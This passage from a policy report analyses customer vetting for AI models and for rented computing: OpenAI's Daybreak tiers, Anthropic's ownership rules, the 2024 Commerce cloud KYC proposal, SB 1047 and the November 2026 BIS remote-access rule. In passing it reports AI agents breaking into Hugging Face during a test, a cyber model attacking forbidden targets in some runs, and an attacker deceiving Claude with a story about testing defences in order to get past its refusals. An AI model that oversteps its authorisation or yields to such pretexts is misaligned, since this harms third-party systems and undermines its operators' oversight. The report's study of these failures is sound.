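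Fernhill can also learn a little from customers who do not apply. Someone who ignores an invitation to apply but keeps sending requests that the ordinary model refuses may want to avoid scrutiny. They may also be a hobbyist who dislikes forms, so Fernhill would need more evidence before closing their account.

A convincing story, like the one GTG-1002 told Claude about testing defences, can defeat this kind of check. Fernhill would learn more by asking the three hotel chains whether they had hired Larkfield. OpenAI requires customers to have permission from the owners of the systems they test, but its published terms do not mention contacting those owners.

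### What vetting leaves to the model's own safeguards

Vetting determines who gets the less restricted model, but the public model may have similar abilities and refuse more requests. OpenAI says that its less restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, beats the public GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Riley reports that Irregular, a security laboratory that tested both, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, much of the benefit of being approved is access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

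The public model's refusals must therefore be hard to bypass, because anyone who can bypass them doesn't need to apply for access to the restricted model. Infobae reported that the GPT-6.2 models resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI then adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusal limits.

Checking customers also does little to prevent harm that no customer intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task in a test. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

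OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. To test this, it gave the model a difficult assignment alongside easy targets that were off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. A rate of 0.07% would still produce about seven violations in 10,000 runs, even if the customer were honest.

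The vetting process has failed at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification of individual Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and invited the users to reapply. In its notice, OpenAI did not state how many accounts were affected or what the fault allowed. OpenAI also refuses to tell rejected applicants which checks they failed, which makes it harder for dishonest applicants to adjust their answers but also prevents honest applicants from correcting errors.

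Outsiders have little evidence of how well this vetting works. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. To judge the vetting, outsiders would also need to know how many applicants OpenAI rejected, how many approved customers later misused their access, and how OpenAI discovered the misuse.

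### Customers who are hard to classify

An independent security researcher without an employer can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. The researcher must be an adult with an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and use a hardware key, a small physical device the user must have to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID and KYC screening. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

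An approved independent researcher gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but the same refusals as everyone else from GPT-6.2 Astra. In its August announcement, OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals, so the rules for independent researchers became stricter within four months. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

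The complaint has some force, because requiring applicants to belong to an organisation checks their legal status but is a poor test of their skill or honesty. A state-backed group can register a company more easily than an independent researcher can find an employer. There is also a reasonable case for the requirement, because an organisation has administrators who can supervise access and usually has more money than an individual to pay for any harm.

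None of OpenAI's customer categories clearly covers a university laboratory. Individuals, enterprises and governments can apply, and Red is open to approved "business and enterprise" organisations. The laboratory would probably have to apply through an administrator of the university's account. It might then struggle to decide who counts as its own personnel, since doctoral students, foreign visitors and collaborators at other universities may all work on one project. The administrator could limit access to a named group but would have to revise the list whenever someone left.

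Having to promise to cover OpenAI's costs could also deter a university. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally make this promise, which might help a state university but not a private one. Approval would not help a virology laboratory, because Daybreak covers only cybersecurity.

OpenAI does not let customers resell Daybreak access, pass it on or build it into a product for others, though it has a separate partner programme for services used by outsiders. A security consultancy can still test a client's systems with the client's permission if its own staff use the model. OpenAI must also approve customers who buy through Amazon Bedrock, so it knows more about them than about people who buy ordinary model access through a reseller. But if an approved consultancy secretly forwarded requests from outsiders, they would come from its own account and network, so OpenAI would have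 to notice something unusual in the requests themselves.

In the last case, criminals take over an approved firm's account. However well OpenAI vetted the firm, it has not vetted them. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must come from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a thief on another network could not simply use a stolen access key. A key from one of the firm's other projects would also fail unless an administrator had enabled Daybreak for that project. These measures would help against credential thieves like Storm-2139.

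They would be less effective against an intruder who was already inside the firm's network. The firm must tell OpenAI as soon as it suspects a takeover, but it may not notice one for weeks. Until then, OpenAI would have to look for changes in the account's requests, which it could compare with the work expected from the original application.

### Ownership rules and other developers' programmes

Anthropic refuses some customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 it extended its regional restrictions to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, such as China. A Singapore company 60% owned by a Chinese company would be ineligible even if all its directors and employees were Singaporean. A 30% stake would fall below the threshold but could still give the investor considerable influence.

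Anthropic's ownership threshold can exclude an honest business that would pass a check on its conduct. It can also fail to exclude a dishonest one, such as the shell company attributed to MiniMax, because Anthropic cannot apply the threshold until it finds the real owner.

Anthropic also varies access by product, selling the same model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. In October 2026 it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, according to Riley. The programme absorbed Project Glasswing, which gave vetted users functions that Anthropic's public models might block.

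Google gave vetted defenders the first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September 2026. Early access lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. How much it helps depends on how quickly they work, because attackers can exploit any flaws that remain when the model is released more widely.

Litan told IT Brew in 2025 that Microsoft's main controls connect its AI services to the login systems that large companies already use. A customer can decide which employees may use a model and revoke access for anyone who leaves. This protects against misuse by unauthorised staff, but Microsoft cannot verify from these controls alone who owns the customer or whether the customer's stated purpose is true.

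### What the law requires of model developers

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier models requires developers to verify their customers' identities. Sanctions law gives American developers a reason to check names, but it does not specify which documents to collect or how to examine a customer's purpose.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a vetting duty. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of how to reduce systemic risk, but it does not define vetting or prescribe an identity check. A developer could meet the Code's commitments with other safeguards that reduced the risk enough.

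California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty if a developer fails to follow its framework, so a promise to vet customers could become enforceable if the framework includes it. Leaving customer vetting out of the framework would not by itself break the law.

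## The 2024 US proposal for cloud customer identification

Cloud providers have come closer than model developers to a legal duty to identify their customers. In January 2021 President Trump told the Commerce Department to write identification rules for cloud providers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. The order had nothing to do with AI. The link to AI came in 2023, when Microsoft called for KYC checks on advanced AI and Egan and Heim worked out how such checks could apply to companies that rent out computing power.

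### Egan and Heim's scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on very few customers. The threshold would be roughly the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Providers could estimate each customer's total computing use from billing records.

The provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing purchases, since a customer might buy a little at a time. It might warn the customer at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and it would end access if the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers use far less computing than a frontier developer does. Orders as large as a frontier developer's also usually go through a sales team, which gives the provider time to ask questions.

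The government would have to keep revising the threshold. Egan and Heim cite estimates that the computing used for training doubles every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest projects would use 8 to 64 times as much after three years, and a fixed threshold would catch many developers well behind the frontier. More efficient training methods could also let a developer build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. The scheme deliberately leaves out small specialised models, including some that could help design biochemical weapons. Monitoring everyone able to train one would burden the industry and produce more information than officials could use.

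Besides verifying identity and ownership, the provider would look for signs of high risk and report customers who showed them to the government. The suggested signs include:

- funding from an unclear source;
- owners, directors or senior managers with strong ties to a country of concern;
- network addresses in such a country, or large flows of data to or from it;
- a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.

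The last sign would fit any company trying to build a better model than its rivals, so it is a poor reason to refuse a customer, though reporting one to the government on that basis is sensible.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would set the threshold, define the high-risk profiles and penalise providers that ignored them. It could also reward whistleblowers and make spot checks, and the small number of customers would make these checks practical. Egan and Heim worried most about customers who stay just under the threshold. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments into smaller ones. A developer could divide a project among several providers in the same way. To detect this, the providers would need to compare their customers, which competition law might restrict.

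Egan and Heim suggested using Trump's 2021 order as the legal basis. Every cloud customer would go through a light check, and those above the threshold a thorough one.

### Which services and customers the Commerce proposal covers

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on January 29, 2024, would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers of any size. Providers would also have to report to the government on foreign customers who train large AI models, but would not have to run deeper checks on them.

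The proposal was based on two executive orders. Order 13984, from 2021, required identity checks on foreign customers and allowed the Commerce Department to exempt some providers and restrict some foreign users. President Biden's Order 14110, from October 2023, added requirements to report large AI training runs and duties concerning foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions.

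The proposal covers any American company that offers infrastructure as a service, even as a reseller or through a free trial, but not foreign subsidiaries. It defines the service as processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". Renting out AI chips clearly qualifies, but selling access to a finished model probably does not, because a customer who only sends prompts cannot install its own operating system or application. The proposal would therefore have done little about the distillation campaigns against Anthropic, which used model access.

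The proposal requires providers to verify only foreign customers, so they must first determine which customers are foreign. US persons are American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. A company is exempt from the checks only if all its beneficial owners are US persons too. A beneficial owner is again anyone with substantial control or a stake of at least 25%. A Delaware company would therefore be subject to the checks if a German living in Berlin owned 30% of it. If five Germans in Berlin each owned 20% and an American manager alone controlled the company, none of the five would be a beneficial owner, and the company would be exempt.

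### What a provider must collect and report

Every provider would need a written customer identification programme suited to its size, services and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to obtain:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it will use the service;
- for a company, the country of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners;
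- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the network addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the time of each access.

A bank must also collect an identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth. The Department of Commerce left out national identification numbers after commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome. The department's list is better suited to tracing an attack afterwards than to establishing who someone is, since investigators usually start with a network address or a payment. Providers also need not ask customers what they want the service for, a step in Egan and Heim's scheme.

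As in banking, the provider would choose its own verification methods, provided that it can form a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity. It would have to plan for customers it cannot verify and offer some remedy to honest people who fail. The draft is unclear about timing, because it calls for verification before an account opens but also lets a provider set terms for using an account while verification continues. Providers would keep their records for two years after an account was closed or last used, whereas banks must keep identity records for five years after closing.

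American providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers had their own customer identification programmes. If a provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. These requirements are much stricter than the Red Flags Rule, which may not cover resellers at all.

Each year, the provider would certify to the department that it had reviewed its programme and updated it for new services and threats. It would also describe its tools for verifying customers and detecting attacks, list its foreign resellers and give the number of foreign accounts it had not verified. Officials could inspect the programme and request an audit. Under the Red Flags Rule, by contrast, the annual report stays inside the firm. The count of unverified accounts would not include impostors who passed the checks.

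A provider that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. A wilful violation could lead to a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

### Reports of large training runs and restrictions on foreign users

A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks, though the provider could go on serving the customer. The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, estimate the number of computing operations in the training run, and give the run's expected dates. It would also describe how the customer protected the trained model and list any security incidents in the previous four years involving unauthorised access to a model.

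The duty depends on the knowledge standard from export law, so a provider could not escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. If the American company has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model, it would have to report the deal.

The department did not settle which models would count. It proposed to publish the technical conditions later and did not commit to a particular amount of computing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, objected that almost any AI model could help a criminal in some way. It added that providers cannot see what software their customers run, and wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own statement about its model.

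BSA, a software industry group, suggested limiting the reports to customers who use a very large, defined amount of computing, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This would address much of the coalition's objection, because a provider can estimate operations from its billing records. A customer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would take at least 116 days to reach that threshold. The provider would have several months to notice, unless the customer split the work among competing providers.

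The proposal also includes two "special measures" against foreign hackers. The Secretary of Commerce could ban or restrict accounts for people in a country where many users rent American cloud services for attacks, or for a particular foreign person with a record of doing so. The Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would not have to act until at least 180 days after the announcement, which would give them time to prepare but would also give a hacking group time to find another supplier.

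### The exemption for deterrence programmes

A provider could avoid most of the identification duties by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The department copied much of the program's design from the Red Flags Rule, including the definition of a red flag, and replaced identity theft with malicious cyber-enabled activity.

| Element | Red Flags Rule | Proposed deterrence programme |
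|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory for firms with covered accounts | Voluntary, in return for an exemption |
| Problem to find | Identity theft | Malicious cyber-enabled activity |
| Fit | Size, complexity and type of business | Size and complexity of the provider, and the nature and scope of its products |
| Categories of red flag | Five | Three: suspicious identity details, suspicious account activity, and notice from customers, victims, police or others |
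| Specific examples | 26, which a firm may consider | None |
| Detection | Reasonable procedures of the firm's choice | The same, including privacy-preserving data sharing "as feasible" |
| Response | Appropriate to the risk, with nine options | Appropriate to the red flag, with nine options |
| Updates | Periodic | Regular |
| First approval | The board or a committee; a senior manager if there is no board | The board, a committee or a senior manager |
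| Outside companies | Oversight of service providers | Oversight of resellers |
| Reporting | Annual report to those who oversee the programme | Annual notice to the Commerce Department |

The provider chooses the red flags that matter for its accounts. It must consider how customers open and use those accounts and what attacks it has experienced. It then needs "reasonable policies and procedures" to detect those red flags. The proposal does not prescribe any software, alert threshold or identity document. The suggested responses closely follow those in the Red Flags Rule but add accepting only trusted payment methods.

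The proposal's approval requirement is looser than the Red Flags Rule's. A provider's first written programme needs approval from its board, a suitable board committee or "a designated employee at the level of senior management", so even a large company with a board could leave the decision to a senior manager. The same options apply to who must be involved in developing and running the programme.

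The government would have more control over the programme's substance than it has under the Red Flags Rule, which lets firms write their programmes without asking permission, though an inspector may examine them later. A cloud provider seeking the exemption would have to submit its deterrence programme to the Secretary of Commerce, who would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would consider whether the provider's ability to detect and respond to red flags was "sufficiently robust" and whether it oversaw its resellers effectively. Cooperating with police investigations and belonging to an industry group for sharing data would also count in the provider's favour. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

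Under the exemption, providers would monitor what customers do instead of checking who they are. That is reasonable for hacking, since an attack can leave traces in network traffic or prompt complaints from victims. It works less well when the concern is who the customer is. Suppose a company in Singapore, secretly controlled by a Chinese military supplier, rents 10,000 chips, pays every bill and never attacks anyone. Under the identification rules, the provider would at least have to ask who owns the company, though the answer might be false. Under the exemption, it might never ask, because its deterrence programme would be meant to detect attempts to compromise computers and data rather than the training of a military model.

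The duty to report large training runs would limit this gap because it also applies to exempt providers. If the Singapore company's project met the technical conditions, the provider would have to report the company's ultimate owner. So an exempt provider would still need identity details from some of its largest customers, including any that approached the threshold gradually. The proposal does not explain how a provider that had stopped collecting these details would obtain them in time.

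### Comments for and against stricter checks

The department received 21 comments when it first asked for ideas in 2021. Many commenters wanted a broad definition of cloud services so that the rules would catch as much foreign hacking as possible, and some opposed any exemptions because they thought these would defeat the purpose of the order. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Motion Picture Association argued in 2022 that the definition should also include web hosting and domain registration. Others doubted the whole idea and expected skilled hackers to get around identity checks. The department responded by proposing checks with a broad reach and exemptions for providers that could show they deterred abuse in another way.

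The coalition told the department in April 2024 to withdraw the proposal. Its main complaint about the identification programme was that the proposal used the term "risk-based" without setting a test of compliance. A provider could assess its risks and choose light checks for a cheap service, but providers, including small companies, could not know whether officials would later accept that choice. Because each violation could cost $250,000, the coalition expected cautious companies to demand documents from everyone, including Americans, since a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking.

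Banks already comply with similarly open-ended rules, so vague wording alone does not make such a rule unworkable. But banks have had decades of guidance and regular contact with examiners, and cloud providers would have started without either.

Estimates of the cost differed widely. The Department of Commerce assumed that checking each new account would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each KYC review and took 31 to 210 days to finish it. A bank's review probably covers much more than this proposal requires, but 20 minutes is optimistic for checking a company with several foreign owners. The department estimated that the rule would cover between 25 and 1,837 companies, while the coalition pointed to a census category with over 17,000.

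The coalition also argued that nobody had shown identity checks would reduce hacking. It relied on a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members come from industry. The committee thought such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and recommended developing a framework of best practices before considering the checks.

Deterrence programmes had more support. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), sent for several trade associations, asked the government to emphasise the exemption over customer identification and to develop more best practices with industry. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, announced a study of how such programmes could work, including through a consortium of providers, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*. The institute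 consulted industry and people with experience of KYC in finance.

The coalition likewise wanted industry to develop and vet deterrence programmes before the department imposed any identity checks, but it considered the exemption too vague to be worth pursuing. The draft contained no deadline for a decision, no grounds for revocation and no right of appeal. One suggested category of red flag was suspicious identity details, but to look for these a provider would have to collect the details that the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary. The coalition asked for examples of specific red flags and guidance on which products needed more elaborate programmes.

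These requests expose a difficulty with method-neutral rules. Companies want to choose their own methods, but they also want to know in advance which choices will satisfy the regulator. Each example or approved method that the department published would give them more certainty but make them less likely to try something else. The department had not shown that identity checks reduce hacking, nor had the industry shown that its own programmes do, and the coalition itself asked for work on measuring how effective those programmes are.

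Some of the coalition's fallback suggestions would have removed most of the identity check. The coalition proposed fully exempting services sold to individuals and small businesses. For other services, providers could treat a customer as American based on any one of three things: an American billing address, an American network address at sign-up, or the customer's own certification. Providers could also accept a foreign individual's statement about their identity unless they had a specific reason to doubt it. Ho Jun Jia, who rented cloud computing with an American executive's name and credit card, could have passed as American under these tests.

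### California's rules for computing clusters

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, on the safety of large AI models, which included a narrower customer identification duty. The duty would have applied to operators of very large computing clusters when a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. A new model was generally covered if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million.

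The operator would have needed written policies for identifying the customer, recording its payment details and business purpose, and assessing whether it planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. The bill did not distinguish between American and foreign customers. Like Egan and Heim, it focused on a few very large projects, but it did not specifically require operators to identify beneficial owners.

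| | Egan and Heim | Commerce proposal | Senate Bill 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | Anyone above a computing threshold | Foreign customers of any size | Anyone renting enough to train a covered model |
| Beneficial owners | Identified and verified | Identified, and verified if foreign | Not specifically required |
| Purpose | Customer gives an overview | No general duty to ask | Operator asks and assesses the answer |
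| Information for government | Reports on high-risk customers | Annual certifications and reports of large training runs | Records if the state attorney general requests them |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He did not single out the customer checks, and the transparency law that California passed the following year does not include them.

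### What remains of the federal proposal

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version of its proposed rule by December 2026, so American cloud providers have no duty under it to identify foreign customers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

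Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the stated basis for the reports on AI training and for most of the duties concerning foreign resellers. He left in place Order 13984, which he had signed himself, and it still offers a basis for the general identity checks, the exemption for deterrence programmes and the special measures. The department could try to finish those parts, but they would be rules against hacking with no special treatment of AI. The export rule of November 2026 on the ownership of customers who rent computing power is based on separate export-control law.

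## Ownership checks on rented computing power under US export rules

Export controls let the US government require a licence before American goods, software or technology go abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Chip sellers and data centres must find out who owns the companies renting the computing power. This rule is in force, unlike the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal.

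### Buying chips and renting them

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban on shipping chips to China by buying them through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. The same requirement applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran, and to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that the requirement also covers these companies' offices and subsidiaries in other countries.

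BIS had advised that the export regulations do not cover computing sold as a service, because the seller does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy 5,000 chips for a subsidiary in Singapore could therefore apparently rent the same number from a Singapore data centre.

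Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to a November analysis in National Law Review (2026). The article links the increase to data centres that companies built to rent computing power to China, and reports a suspicion that some of the chips were also diverted there.

### The claim that such rentals were already unlawful

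BIS now maintains that many of these rentals broke the 2023 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying the rule "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips sent to a Chinese buyer or user. BIS interprets the phrase "for an entity" to include a Chinese company that bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that violated the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves.

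The reading has some basis in ordinary language. If a data centre buys 5,000 chips to serve a single Chinese tenant, it is natural to say it bought them for that tenant. A rule that ignored such arrangements would also be easy to avoid.

There is considerable evidence against reading the 2023 rule as covering rented computing power. The rule did not expressly mention renting, and BIS's advice on computing services suggested that the rule did not cover it. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS explained the 2023 requirement without mentioning remote users. It also said that legitimate data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had, provided their activities otherwise complied with the regulations. BIS could argue that a data centre renting mainly to a Chinese company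 never met that condition.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". A data centre that relied on the earlier advice now has to decide whether to report itself for conduct that BIS considers a violation but that may have been lawful.

### When a sale needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply with it even though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations.

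A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another restricted country. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules, and aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. The same requirement applies to re-exports between foreign countries and to transfers within one. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it may still grant a licence.

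The requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country, including those run by American companies. It doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, National Law Review notes, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the requirement, which would apply if the same chips were in Malaysia.

Under the rule, computing power that a Chinese company rents counts towards the threshold whether the company rents it directly or through an intermediary. BIS also counts access by a customer with no Chinese owners if that customer trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

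A Malaysian developer might rent 1,000 chips and supply a model to a retailer in Shanghai. A check on the developer's owners would find only Malaysians. To discover the Shanghai connection, the data centre would need information about the developer's customers, and so would the company selling chips to the data centre. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to this information.

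BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so a retailer relying on it couldn't run a chatbot on the same chips.

### What a seller must learn about its customers' customers

Section 744.24 uses the knowledge standard from export law, but BIS added an explanatory note that makes it much harder for a seller to claim ignorance. The seller must obtain and be able to produce information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. Another article in National Law Review (2026) advises that BIS expects sellers to keep records of these checks.

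If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, that is a red flag for the seller. BIS will presume that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before going ahead. Even if the data centre has a good reason to refuse, such as a confidentiality agreement with its customers, the seller would still have to resolve the red flag another way or apply for a licence.

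Before a sale, Nvidia and other sellers will therefore have to ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers and what it has found out about who owns them. Even if the sale needs no licence, they must warn the buyer that it will need one if it later uses the chips for restricted rentals above the threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

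BIS had already begun to make customer checks a condition of chip sales. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies receiving certain advanced chips in China to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised users.

The November rule is specific about what sellers and data centres must look for but gives them considerable freedom in how they look.

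| Question | What BIS has fixed | What companies must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ownership matters? | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country | How to trace the owners and what evidence to accept |
| How much computing power matters? | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | How to measure what restricted companies can use |
| Which data centres count together? | Those that share resources and workloads as a unified whole | Whether particular sites meet that description |
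| Does access through others count? | Yes | How to learn about a customer's own customers |
| What if information is missing? | The seller presumptively knows of a prohibited use | What would resolve the red flag |

A data centre could begin its ownership checks with a questionnaire and a company register, or pay investigators to examine the owners of its largest customers. BIS does not prescribe either method. The seller has to judge these checks from records that the data centre supplies. If the seller accepts a convincing but false account and there were no warning signs, it would have a good argument that it lacked knowledge.

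The ownership test is also ambiguous. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the note refers to "direct or indirect ownership or control". Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be defining "ultimate parent" broadly to include control as well as ownership. The wording it quotes sets no minimum percentage, unlike the 25% test for beneficial owners in the 2024 proposal. If a company in Beijing owns 30% of a Singapore customer and can appoint most of its directors, the data centre must record the connection, but it is unclear whether the customer also counts as a Chinese company for the licence requirement.

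### Chips that are already installed

A check at the time of sale would miss a data centre that finds Chinese customers a year later. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same building. The owner or operator needs a licence before making the change. This applies even to an owner that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

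In practice, a data centre has to keep checking customers after they sign up. A customer could grow until the total passes the threshold, or a Chinese company could buy a Singaporean customer. The original chip seller might not know about either event.

Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to restricted companies when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19. An application still pending on that date may not be enough. Data centres that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying more chips.

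WilmerHale observes that BIS has not identified the prohibition that such a licence would lift. BIS also does not define in this provision what counts as a "significant" amount of computing power, although it appears to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. The deadline is awkward for a data centre whose main customer is Chinese, because applying for a licence may give BIS evidence of rentals that BIS already considers unlawful under the 2023 rule.

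### How much computing the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its highest processing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 when restricted companies can use 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300 chips would be enough.

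At 16 bits per operation, an H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A reasonable estimate of actual use might be 40% of that. In 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds, 758 chips would then perform:

*758 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations*

At that rate, a customer would need almost 13 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The US threshold therefore applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer. A customer renting 10,000 H100s would exceed it 13 times over. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip controls, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

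The threshold applies to the computing power a customer can use at one time, not the total number of operations it performs. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s for a year could perform about 8.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 40% utilization and stay below the threshold. Another renting 800 H100s for a single day would exceed the threshold, even though it would perform less than 1% as many operations. Egan and Heim's running total of purchases would have ranked the first company higher.

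BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large customer's chips among several buildings. Linked data centers include separate sites connected over a network if the sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 400 H100s for a Chinese customer in Johor and another 400 in Singapore would exceed the threshold if the two sites were linked in this way.

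A customer can still divide its demand among unconnected providers. Suppose a Chinese company wants 3,000 H100s, about four times the threshold. If five unrelated data centres each supply 600, each provides about 9.5 million TPP. Even if all five correctly identified the customer and its Chinese parent, none would need a licence under the new threshold. They have no duty to compare customer lists, so each may be unaware of the other four.

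Splitting the chips across five distant sites makes them less useful for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data and cannot easily do so as fast as they could at one site. The customer could still use them for separate experiments, smaller models, or answering requests from users. If the customer joined the sites into a single pool, BIS could argue that they were linked, but the providers would need to know that the customer had done this.

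Under BIS's 50% reading, the 2023 rule could cover some of these arrangements if the providers are small. In the examples below, the provider has only one restricted customer.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | Above the new threshold? | More than 50% of the data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 31.7 million | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | No |
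| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |

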